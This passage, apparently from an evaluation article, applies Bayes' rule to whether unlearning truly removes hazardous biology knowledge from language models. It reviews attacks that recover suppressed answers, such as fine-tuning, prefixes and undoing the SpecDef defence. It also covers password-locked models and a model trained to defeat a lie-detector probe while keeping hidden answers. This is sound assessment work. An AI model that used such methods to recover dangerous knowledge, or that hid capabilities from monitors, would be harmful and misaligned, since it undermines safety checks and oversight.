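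Whether an attack works can depend on small details. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines tiny networks that output which attributes an input has, after training has stopped them outputting attribute B. In some of these networks, B and another attribute, A, lay in opposite directions along one axis. Restoring one saved number, B's bias, let these networks detect B again. Another attack, which ignored the sign of B's suppressed score, gave wrong results on inputs without B, presumably because a strong A then looked like a strong B.

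### The miss probability as a weighted sum

If the knowledge is present, some mechanism is hiding it. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the probabilities of the different mechanisms, given that the knowledge is present. These weights add up to 1. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the attack's power against each. The attack misses mechanism 1 with probability 1 − s₁, and this case has weight w₁. Adding up the cases gives the overall miss probability:

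1 − s = w₁(1 − s₁) + w₂(1 − s₂) + w₃(1 − s₃) + …

Suppose the tester runs an automatic search for a single piece of text that restores the answers when placed before any question. The assessor thinks the search would probably succeed if the model's output were blocked, would seldom succeed if its computation were disrupted, and could not succeed if each fact needed its own text. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

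| Hiding mechanism | Weight before | Power | Weight × miss probability | Weight after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output block | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Disrupted computation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Each fact hidden separately | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.40 | 1 |

The miss probability is 0.40. If we take f as zero for simplicity, a null result multiplies the odds that the knowledge is present by 0.40, so 9 to 1 becomes 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%. (With f at 0.05, the odds would be 3.8 to 1.) An assessor who forgot the less likely mechanisms and considered only the output block would have used a miss probability of 0.1, arrived at odds of 0.9 to 1, or 47%, and concluded that the knowledge was more likely gone than present.

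The table's last column is each mechanism's contribution divided by the total, such as 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15. Out of 1,000 models, 900 hold the knowledge: 540 behind an output block, 270 behind disrupted computation and 90 with each fact hidden separately. The attack fails on 54, 216 and 90 of these, respectively, and on all 100 models that have lost the knowledge. An output block was the most likely mechanism before the attack, but it accounts for only 54 of the 360 failures on models that hold the knowledge.

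The failure makes removal more likely, but it also makes the mechanisms that the attack is bad at detecting more likely. The probability that the knowledge is gone rises from 10% to 22%, and the probability that the model hides each fact separately rises from 9% to 20%. Both grow by the same factor because the attack was certain to fail in either case. A second search of the same kind would be less informative, since its average power against the remaining possibilities is about 0.26, compared with 0.60 for the first.

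### A lie detector that falls silent

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a probe that works very well against one kind of hiding. It adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The Probe of Internal Recognition gives a model a question with its answer options and records the model's internal state at the end of each option. Using questions the model is known to answer correctly, Dingeto averages the difference between the state for the right option and those for the wrong ones to get a direction that represents "correct". On a new question, Dingeto takes the option whose state lies furthest along that direction to be the one the model recognises.

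Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The probe still picked the right option with accuracies of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models didn't know, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected by chance. It also scored 0.93 on a model that other researchers had trained to answer properly only after a password.

Unlearning with RMU, by contrast, lowered the score on Google's Gemma 2 from 0.85 to 0.39. The baseline for unknown questions was 0.35, and the margins of error overlap. Dingeto treats a score this low as evidence that the model has lost the knowledge rather than withheld it. In another run that unlearned only cybersecurity, the cybersecurity score fell to 0.34 while biology fell less, from 0.91 to 0.68, so the probe still worked.

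The second half of that conclusion is much better supported than the first. Łucki and colleagues studied an RMU version of another model, Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after. When they tried to read answers from its intermediate layers by converting the internal states into words, even the best layer scored only 31.8%. But fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which by design excluded the hazardous material, raised the model's score to 61.6%. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model hundreds of answers about dangerous biology, so the weights must still have held most of them.

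Dingeto doesn't dispute that fine-tuning can bring knowledge back, but counts it as erased if no prompt, password or trigger restores the ability while the weights stay the same. The RMU model that Łucki and colleagues attacked fails this test too, because they found a piece of text that raised its score to 53.9% when placed before the questions, without changing the weights. The comparison between the two studies is imperfect because Dingeto's clearest result is on Gemma 2. On an RMU version of Zephyr, the probe's score fell only to 0.46.

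When a probe finds nothing, the internal states may still contain the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that their decoders, which write out whole answers, recovered content that simpler probes had missed in RMU models. They trained the decoders on other items in the forget set, so this result is convincing only to the extent that those items don't reveal the tested answers.

Dingeto's probe can therefore distinguish a model that computes the answer but withholds it from one that doesn't compute it in a form the probe can read. A null result doesn't show whether the weights have lost the answer, or whether they still hold it and the computation that retrieves it has been disrupted. The probe can distinguish the first two cases only if the developer hasn't trained the model against it. When Dingeto trained one model this way, the probe's score fell to 0.34, against a baseline of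 0.31, although the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly when given its trigger.

How much the null result should lower the odds that the knowledge is still there depends on how the developer did the unlearning. The probe's accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 is the share of questions it got right, not its power to detect hidden knowledge. Its power against an output block is probably higher, say 0.95, because every model that withheld answers scored far above the baseline. Suppose its power against disrupted computation is 0.05, the same as f. If the developer had only trained the model to withhold answers, an assessor might give the output block a weight of 0.9 and disrupted computation 0.1. The null result would then lower the odds from 9 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1, a probability of 57%. If the developer had used RMU, the weights might be reversed, and the null result would lower the odds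 only to 8.1 to 1, or 89%.

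## Setting the prior from the record of earlier unlearning methods

Every calculation so far has started from odds of 9 to 1 that the model still holds the knowledge. An assessor can estimate such odds by looking at similar models that others have unlearned and then attacked, and counting how many had really lost the knowledge. These models are the comparison class. Choosing it takes judgement, because the count depends on which methods, kinds of knowledge and attacks the class includes.

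### Retraining on some facts to test others

Deeb and Roger produced the clearest early evidence in 2024. They retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and then questioned them on others. They tested Llama 3 8B on four sets of facts. The model had learned three of them in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text: the years of 20th-century events, questions from a broad exam called MMLU, and a filtered version of WMDP. The fourth was a list of random birthdays for invented people, which they taught the model by fine-tuning.

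The researchers tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on sentences that state wrong answers, and gradient difference, a common method that trains the model to do worse on the forget set while training it normally on the retain set. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method could not succeed just by disrupting the model's answers in one format.

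The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method. This ratio overstates recovery a little, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a model that has lost all the knowledge still has a recovery rate of 38%. But a rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is about four-fifths of the way from guessing back to the original. Even when RMU was strong enough to push retain accuracy down to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

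For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed under 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a superficial way that is easy to reverse, though they had only one dataset of this kind. Because the hazardous biology in the running example came from pretraining, an assessor should leave out successes on facts that researchers had added shortly before unlearning, including most results on TOFU, a popular set of questions about invented authors.

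Low recovery could also mean that the attack is bad at finding hidden facts, so Deeb and Roger tested it on facts they had deliberately hidden. They froze the second half of a model's layers and taught it invented birthdays until it scored 98%. Then they froze the first half, which kept what it had learned, and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. They used other invented birthdays as the retain set, to push the model towards hiding facts person by person. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%, about the same as on the retained ones.

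### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues covered more methods in 2025. They applied eight to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions from each training run, and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They optimised each attack to work on any question, so that it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer. The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions for the best version from each method, and a measure of conversational ability from 0 to 1.

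| Method | Before attack | After best input-space attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
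| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

GradDiff (gradient difference) and TAR left models that struggled to write fluent text. A developer would not release such models, so they are weak evidence about models that a developer would release. The other six methods preserved the model's usefulness. After the best tampering attack, all six scored between 57% and 71%, far above the 32.5% expected from a model that still knows a tenth of the answers. By that standard, none of the six had removed the knowledge. Fine-tuning could undo them within 16 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

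The prior depends as much on which attacks are in the record as on which methods are. For RepNoise, RR and PB&J, the best input-space attack raised the score by only one or two points. Someone who had seen only input-space attacks might have concluded that three of the six methods removed the knowledge, and set the prior at even odds. The prior has to come from the strongest attacks available, even if the assessor plans to run a weaker one.

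### What later work adds

TAR is the only method in the table whose score did not come close to the original after tampering. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from ten earlier defences, including TAR, at five learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. At the lowest rate, TAR scored 31% after 510 steps, which a tester would probably have recorded as a null result. At five times that rate, it passed 60% in about 126 steps. At the highest rate, every unlearned model passed 60% within 20 to 66 steps on average.

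Some of that gain was probably new learning. An ordinary Llama model with no unlearning started at 48% on the same test and passed 60% in 10 steps, so the training raised scores even where there was nothing to recover, and the speed of the gain is more informative than the final score.

Rosati and colleagues also built a defence called SpecDef, which makes fine-tuning fail without removing any knowledge. It multiplies parts of some layers by a large number, such as 10,000, and adds a layer after each that divides by the same number. The model's answers stay the same, but a small change to the dividing layer now has an effect 10,000 times larger. Any learning rate big enough to teach the model something breaks it instead. Fine-tuning a model unlearned with ELM could recover the answers in a few dozen steps, but after they applied SpecDef, every run collapsed almost at once.

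An attacker who understands how SpecDef works can provably undo it. The attacker splits each altered layer into several and spreads the multiplication across them. With four layers in place of one, a factor of 10,000 becomes four factors of 10. This makes the model larger, in proportion to the number of layers added. Without this attack, repeated failures to recover the knowledge by fine-tuning would have looked like evidence that SpecDef had removed it.

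Two other projects looked inside the models for an explanation. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much each neuron pushes the model towards or away from a forgotten answer. Common unlearning methods left much of the push towards the answer in place and added new pushes against it. On a small Llama model, six such methods cut accuracy on facts about celebrities from 92% to 0%. After the researchers retrained the model on a tenth of the forgotten facts, accuracy on the others rose to between 18% and 68%. With their own method, SSIUU, which penalises new pushes against the answer, it rose only to 15%.

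Guessing would score about 33% on this test, so a model that had simply lost the facts should do better than SSIUU's 15%. The result is consistent with SSIUU removing some facts and still suppressing others, and it seems too ambiguous to count as a removal.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested unlearning methods without retraining the model, so the test could not have retaught it what it had lost. They trained a probe to tell passages a model had memorised from close paraphrases, then tested it on passages the probe had not seen. After each of five published unlearning methods was applied to a small test model, the probe still separated memorised passages from paraphrases perfectly. But the probe detects signs of memorised wording, not answers about biology. On Pythia-70M, the gap between the probe's score and its baseline was also more than half as large with random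 weights as with trained ones. The results therefore give only modest support to the claim that unlearning leaves some information behind.

Shankar and colleagues' survey of work up to mid-2026 found no true forgetting, which it defines as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. A method could miss that standard and still have removed the dangerous answers, so the survey supports a high prior that knowledge remains but does not justify counting every method it covers as a failure.

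### A method that may have worked

Sondej and Yang (2025) began the most serious challenge to this record in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They argue that earlier methods failed by damaging knowledge that many facts share. When they trained a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it also forgot that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. An attacker who retrains the model on any similar facts repairs the shared knowledge, which also restores the forgotten fact.

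In 50 unlearning runs, a later fine-tuning attack could reverse only the forgetting that happened after general performance had worsened by 0.1%. Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, therefore identifies patterns common across many texts and removes them from each update before changing the weights, so that the change affects only what is specific to the fact. If they are right, the 5% drop that Deeb and Roger allowed was large enough to guarantee that unlearning would fail.

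Xiao, Xu and colleagues tested CIR in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) and added a related technique, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which also removes the common patterns from the training objective. They used Deeb and Roger's attack on Llama-3.1-8B, retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the other 20%. The first row of the table gives the original model's scores, and the other rows give scores after the attack.

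| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (not attacked) | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 49.8% | 54.6% | 64.3% |
| CIR | 29.7% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| CIR + MCU | 26.4% | 31.6% | 30.9% |

The CIR rows use a version of the method that disrupts the output of certain layers. General performance barely changed, with MMLU scores of 65.1% before CIR and MCU on biology and 64.5% after. Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack tailored to their own method, training the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal states on the facts available to the attacker. MCU withstood this attack much better than CIR alone.

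CIR thus partly held up when a second group tested it, though the scores on cybersecurity and years suggest that a fair amount of the knowledge remained. With MCU added, the biology score is about what a model without the knowledge would get, which is the closest result in this record to a removal.

There are reasons to hesitate before counting MCU as one. The biology test had only about 29 questions, and the evidence comes from MCU's developers, who chose its main setting partly because it gave low scores after the attack. They had therefore tuned the method against the test it then passed. With one other setting, the biology score after the attack was 36.7%.

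A deeper problem is that the attack works by repairing what the facts share, whereas CIR and MCU are designed to leave the shared part alone and change what is specific to each fact. Deeb and Roger had warned that their attack might fail if unlearning hid each fact in its own place, and these methods come close to that. Xiao and colleagues explain MCU's success by arguing that training on related facts cannot reconstruct the fact-specific changes. Even if this is correct, the weights may still hold the answers, and some other attack might find them. The paper leaves jailbreaks and several other kinds of attack to future work.

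Newer claims have been tested less. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), published in November, reports that a model unlearned with a modified version of NPO stayed close to a model trained without the forget set while an attacker fine-tuned the unlearned model on a tenth of that set. This is the right comparison, but the attack was small. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that leaves almost no trace of the forgotten facts in ordinary answers, but reports that the method does worse when an attacker fine-tunes on the whole forget set. This result is hard to interpret because the attack may reteach the facts.

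### Turning the record into odds

None of the six usable methods in Che and colleagues' table removed the knowledge. Six failures can't rule out that one method in ten works, so it would be a mistake to set the chance of removal at zero.

Let r be the unknown share of such methods that remove the knowledge. One way to begin is to treat every value of r from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which is called a uniform prior. The probability of six failures in a row is (1 − r)⁶, so high values of r become much less plausible after the count. The probability that the next method works is the average of r, weighted by how plausible each value now is. For k removals among n methods, the average comes to:

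(k + 1) / (n + 2)

With k = 0 and n = 6, this is 1/8, or 12.5%, so the odds that the knowledge is still present are 7 to 1.

A uniform prior may be too favorable to unlearning, because it treats half of all methods working as just as plausible as almost none working. Statisticians often use Jeffreys's prior instead, which puts more weight on values of r near 0 and near 1. This seems reasonable if methods tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons. The average then becomes (k + ½) / (n + 1), which is 1/14, or about 7%, giving odds of 13 to 1 against.

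Odds of 9 to 1 against removal, or a 10% chance of removal, lie between these. This estimate is for a developer who has used a current unlearning method on knowledge from pretraining and kept the model useful. It is a round number because six cases can't support anything more precise.

### How well the count fits a new model

The formula treats the six methods as separate trials, but four of them (RMU, its variant RMU + LAT, RR and RepNoise) scramble the model's internal states when it processes hazardous text. If these four fail for the same reason, they count as roughly one trial, and the record becomes no removals in three trials instead of six.

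Rosati and colleagues recovered high scores from three more methods, NPO and two related methods. If those models were still useful, including them would make the record no successes in nine. Also including CIR with MCU as a full success would make it one in ten.

The count also depends on whether some attacks retaught the knowledge. Che and colleagues fine-tuned some models on biology papers, including papers from the forget set, so a high score afterwards need not mean that the knowledge had survived. There is better evidence that it survived four of the six methods. Deeb and Roger's attack recovered facts from RMU and RepNoise without training on those facts. RR (circuit breaking) lost its effect when other researchers fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia text. RMU + LAT is close enough to RMU that the same conclusion probably applies. If we exclude the other two methods, ELM and PB&J,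 the count is zero out of four.

| Count | Chance of removal, uniform prior | Chance of removal, Jeffreys's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6: the usable methods | 12.5% (7 to 1 for presence) | 7.1% (13 to 1) |
| 0 of 3: related methods merged | 20% (4 to 1) | 12.5% (7 to 1) |
| 0 of 4: recoveries unlikely to be reteaching | 16.7% (5 to 1) | 10% (9 to 1) |
| 0 of 9: three later methods added | 9.1% (10 to 1) | 5% (19 to 1) |
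| 1 of 10: CIR + MCU added as a removal | 16.7% (5 to 1) | 13.6% (6.3 to 1) |

Across these counts, the odds that the knowledge is still present range from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1. So 9 to 1 is a fair prior for a model the assessor knows nothing unusual about.

An assessor who knows which method the developer used can usually set a better prior. Because the scrambling methods are similar, their record is weaker evidence about an unfamiliar kind of unlearning but stronger evidence about another scrambling method. If the developer used a new variant of RMU, the failures of the most similar methods should raise the odds above 9 to 1.

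If the developer used CIR with MCU, the six failures are a poor guide, because Sondej and Yang give a specific reason why those methods failed and built their own to avoid it. Odds of about 2 to 1 that the knowledge is still present seem defensible, but that is a judgement about one line of research, and no count supports it. If the assessor has already lowered the odds because MCU passed Deeb and Roger's attack in published tests, another pass on a very similar model should lower them only a little further, because it is largely the same evidence.

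### Models that never learned the material

Developers can also keep dangerous text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For the strictest version, they dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, with no visible loss of general ability.

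They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores at all, as one would expect if they had no hazardous knowledge to recover.

The WMDP questions are open to shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. One attack on the filtered models' internal states raised their scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the version with separate ratings, so it may have improved their test-taking without recovering any biology knowledge.

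Rosati and colleagues got a less favourable result. In their test, the strictly filtered model started at 41% and passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest learning rate. That is much sooner than the 10,000 steps would suggest, though differences in the questions or the training text may partly explain it. The unlearned models were still faster, needing at most about 66 steps at that rate. At a third of that rate, they passed 60% within about 70 steps, while the filtered model had reached only 48% after 510. The comparison is rough because the filtered model has a different design and learns more slowly in general, but it suggests that the unlearned models still had the knowledge.

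The six unlearning failures are almost no evidence about a filtered model, since nobody tried to remove anything from it. If one successful project were the whole record, the uniform prior would give a two-thirds chance that the knowledge is absent, but one case is too few to rely on. The assessor should ask how much hazardous text got past the filter and whether the model could infer the answers from the biology that remained in its training data. Absence from the weights also gives limited protection. The filtered models could answer hazardous questions when the relevant passage was in the prompt, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined supplying the passage with fine-tuning.

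*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method between filtering and unlearning. Each source in the training data gets its own small set of neurons, drawn from a common pool, while the rest of the network learns from every source. Facts found in only one source tend to be stored in that source's neurons, which the developer can later switch off. In a model trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, switching off one article's neurons affected the model's knowledge of facts unique to that article about as much as retraining without it. In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, the removal withstood a fine-tuning attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than 10 steps.

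Here the prior depends on what "switched off" means. The program identifies an article's neurons from its title. If the developer has only stopped the model from using those neurons, anyone with the weights and the code can turn them back on, and the knowledge is certainly still present. If the developer has set those neurons' weights to zero, the model is much closer to a filtered model than to one treated with any of the six methods in the count.

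## Turning an attack's score into a likelihood ratio

The examples so far have mostly assumed values for s and f, but an attack gives a tester a score, such as 45 right answers out of 157. To apply Bayes' rule, the tester needs the probability of that score under each hypothesis.

### 45 right answers out of 157

Suppose a tester fine-tunes an unlearned model and then asks it 157 four-option biology questions, the number that Deeb and Roger held back for testing. The model gets 45 right, or 28.7%. Blind guessing would get about 39 right on average and would get 45 or more right about one time in six, so this is a null result.

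Suppose also that the model would have answered 60% correctly if the attack had restored its knowledge. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of 45 right answers and 112 wrong ones is proportional to p⁴⁵ × (1 − p)¹¹². Dividing the value for guessing (p = 0.25) by the value for restored knowledge (p = 0.6) gives:

(0.25 / 0.6)⁴⁵ × (0.75 / 0.4)¹¹² ≈ 3 × 10¹³

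The score is about 30 trillion times as likely if the attack restored nothing as it is if the attack restored 60% accuracy. Both hypotheses are about the attack, so this ratio does not measure the strength of the evidence that the knowledge is gone. A model that has lost the knowledge will score about 25% after the attack, and so will a model that still has it if the attack failed to extract it.

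Let g(x) be the probability of x right answers when the attack restores nothing, and h(x) the probability when it succeeds. On a model that holds the knowledge, the score follows a mixture of the two, weighted by s and the miss probability:

P(x if present) = s × h(x) + (1 − s) × g(x)

If the knowledge is gone, and we ignore false recoveries for the moment, the probability is just g(x). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio for presence:

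likelihood ratio = (1 − s) + s × h(x) / g(x)

Here h(x) / g(x) is one in 30 trillion. If the attack misses one in five models that retain the knowledge, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 plus a negligible amount. The odds that the knowledge is present fall from 9:1 to 1.8:1, a probability of 64%.

Asking ten times as many questions would make h(x) / g(x) even smaller, but the likelihood ratio would still be 0.2. The extra questions would make it clearer whether the attack worked on this model, but not how often it fails on models that still have the knowledge.

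### When the attack brings back only part of the knowledge

Real attacks often score in between. Suppose the model had answered 63 questions correctly, or 40%. Fewer than one guessing model in 40,000 would do that well. But if the assessor considers only two possibilities, guessing and 60% accuracy, the score still favours guessing by 51 to 1, because a model with 60% accuracy is even less likely to get exactly that score. The formula then gives 0.22, almost the same as for a clear failure.

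The mistake comes from the mixture, which leaves out partial recovery. Suppose that on a model with the knowledge, the attack restores 60% accuracy with probability 0.6, restores 40% with probability 0.2, and fails with probability 0.2. The table gives the likelihood ratio for presence with and without the partial recovery. The last column also assumes that 5% of models without the knowledge reach 40% accuracy after the attack, for reasons explained below.

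| Right answers | Success or miss only | With partial recovery | With false recoveries too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (29%) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 51 (32%) | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 57 (36%) | 0.20 | 18 | 3.3 |
| 63 (40%) | 0.22 | 1,100 | 4.0 |

For a score of 45, the choice of column hardly matters. For a score of 63, the odds end up at 2 to 1, 10,000 to 1 or 36 to 1, depending on what the assessor thought the attack might do. The last seems the most reasonable, but an assessor who picks the mixture after seeing the score can get almost any answer. The assessor should therefore write down the mixture before the attack, when the tester sets the threshold.

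A model that still knows a tenth of the answers and guesses the rest would have an accuracy of 32.5%. A score of 45 out of 157 is almost exactly as probable at that accuracy as at 25%, the accuracy of guessing alone. The score is therefore no evidence against a remnant this small, even if the attack always recovers knowledge that remains. More questions would help here, because on the full set of 1,273 the two accuracies would be about six standard deviations apart.

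Scoring items individually can also help, because an average dilutes a small amount of remaining knowledge. In *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this on systems that recognise the same person or vehicle in different images. They deliberately let a system keep learning from 14 of the 676 identities it was supposed to forget, about 2%. When they ranked the identities one by one against models that had never seen them, all 14 came in the top 15. A test based on the average over all identities detected nothing until the system kept learning from 5% of them. So s can depend on how the same model is scored, and it always depends on how much knowledge there is to find.

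### False recoveries

The last column of the table allowed for models that do well after an attack without having held the knowledge. Feng and colleagues give several examples of how this happens.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset, then tested it on other questions from the same set. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known any of the answers, yet its accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can learn without learning the facts. If the same attack had been run on an unlearned model, the rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

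O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false claims about hazardous biology, hoping to make the models more resistant to attack. The training often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. False claims should not teach a model true answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the training familiarised the models with biology in a way that helped them exploit shortcuts in the test.

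Input-space attacks can have the same problem. Łucki and colleagues found a prefix of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's score on the WMDP biology questions to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues point out that a prefix of that length can carry about 1,500 bits, while encoding the right option for 55% of roughly 1,300 questions takes about 1,430. In principle, then, the prefix has enough room to contain the answers itself. But the search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no obvious way to find hundreds of other answers and encode them.

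Their next experiment is better evidence. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy and seven questions to search for a prefix. When they put the prefix in front of the questions for the ordinary Llama model, which had not had this training, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The gain is too large to ignore, but some of it may have come from the prefix helping the model use what it already knew. The model scored well above 25% without the prefix, so it knew some of the biology. A model that had never seen any hazardous biology would have been a cleaner control.

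An attack's score also depends on the answer format. The 53.9% comes from checking which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. When Feng and colleagues used the same kind of attack but judged the answer from the text the model wrote, the score was 26.3%. The prefix may have improved the model's choice of letters without restoring any biology knowledge, which would make the first score a false recovery, or it may have restored the knowledge but disrupted the model's writing, which would make the second a miss. The two scores don't show which happened, but they weaken the case, made earlier from the 53.9% alone, that a prompt can bring this model's knowledge back. The evidence from fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples is stronger, though it also relied on multiple-choice answers. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks recovered much less when they scored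 the full text of each option, especially on models unlearned with NPO.

Selecting the best result also raises f. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and reported the highest. Their control model, which had never seen the birthdays, reached 31.2% this way. That is a better baseline for their attack than 25%, because the best of several scores from guessing is usually above their average.

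The remedy in every case is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. *UNO* (2025) does this with image generators, fine-tuning both the unlearned models and a model retrained without the data to be forgotten on 20 examples of that data. On handwritten digits, the retrained model then produced more of the forgotten class than any unlearned model did, so relearning there was no sign of leftover knowledge. On photographs of faces, every unlearned model produced more than the retrained one. Without the control, both results would have looked like failures of unlearning, though each figure comes from a single run.

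### Why a high f also weakens a failure

False recoveries weaken the evidence from failures as well as from successes. The likelihood ratio of a null result is (1 − s) / (1 − f), so as the false-recovery rate f rises, the denominator shrinks and the ratio moves towards 1. The table keeps s at 0.8 and starts from odds of 9 to 1.

| f | Ratio for a null result | Odds after a null result | Odds after a success |
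|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 1.9 to 1 | 144 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 2.6 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 3.6 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 6 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

When f is 0.05, an attack on a model without the knowledge should usually fail. With an f of 0.7, the attack would usually appear to succeed even on that model, so a failure is unlikely whether or not the model has the knowledge, and it does little to distinguish the two cases.

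*More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of…'* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the reason with a hypothetical forensic case. A Ms Johnson says she spat on a Mr Smith while he was attacking her. The police arrest him within 20 minutes, in the same T-shirt, and the laboratory finds only his own DNA on it. If she did spit on him, two things must have happened: her DNA failed to transfer or the laboratory missed it (probability t₀), and nobody else's DNA was on the shirt (probability b₀). If she did not, only the second is needed. The likelihood ratio is t₀ × b₀ / b₀ = t₀, because the probability of there being no stray DNA cancels out.

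An attack on a language model works the same way if it is equally likely to teach the answers to models with and without the knowledge. On a model with the knowledge, it fails only if it neither finds the knowledge nor teaches it afresh. If s, the success rate on models with the knowledge, is 0.8 and f, the rate on models without it, is 0.5, the probability of failing to find the knowledge must be 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.5 is 0.2. So the attack finds hidden knowledge only 60% of the time, and the other 20 percentage points of its success rate come from teaching. A tester who measured s but never ran the control would use a likelihood ratio of about 0.2, when the correct ratio is 0.4.

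### Measuring both distributions

The best way to get s and f is to train many models with the data and many without, run the same test on all of them, and compare the scores. This costs far too much for large language models. Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, could do it because the models were small and each took 3 to 18 minutes to retrain. They forecast how much the prices of S&P 500 shares will fluctuate.

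Ye trained 3,200 pairs of models. One model in each pair learned from all the data and the other from everything except the part to be deleted, usually a single year. Ye then measured each model's forecasting errors on the deleted data, which should be smaller if the model had trained on them. There were ten models of each kind for each combination of model design, deleted year and training period. To compare the two groups, Ye divided the difference between their average errors by the typical spread within a group. This measure is called d′, and it is zero when the two groups have the same average error.

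Across 100 combinations, d′ ranged from −0.4 to 14.0 and was below 2 in 17% of them. The models had memorised a lot about 2020, the year of the COVID crash, and their scores usually showed it. They had memorised little about calm years, so a model trained on a calm year could score the same as one not trained on it.

We can turn d′ into the quantities in Bayes' rule by assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and setting the threshold so that f is 0.05.

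| d′ | s | Ratio for a null result | Odds after a null result | Probability of presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.8 to 1 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 to 1 | 8% |

Larger values would make the ratio even smaller, but ten models of each kind are too few to estimate how often a score falls that far from the average.

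An assessor who has both curves doesn't need the threshold. The likelihood ratio is the height of the curve for models with the data at the observed score, divided by the height of the curve for models without the data at that score. Using this ratio can change the verdict. When d′ is 2, a score just short of the threshold counts as a null result, and the table's ratio, which is an average over all null results, would lower the odds to 3.4 to 1. But the likelihood ratio at that score is more than 3, so the score is evidence that the data are still there.

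Ye also found that a model can do well on data it has never seen. In one case, the rank correlation between forecast and actual fluctuations in 2020 was 0.55 for models trained on that year's data and 0.51 for models retrained without it. An attack that treated accurate forecasts for 2020 as proof that a model had kept the data would have an f close to 1.

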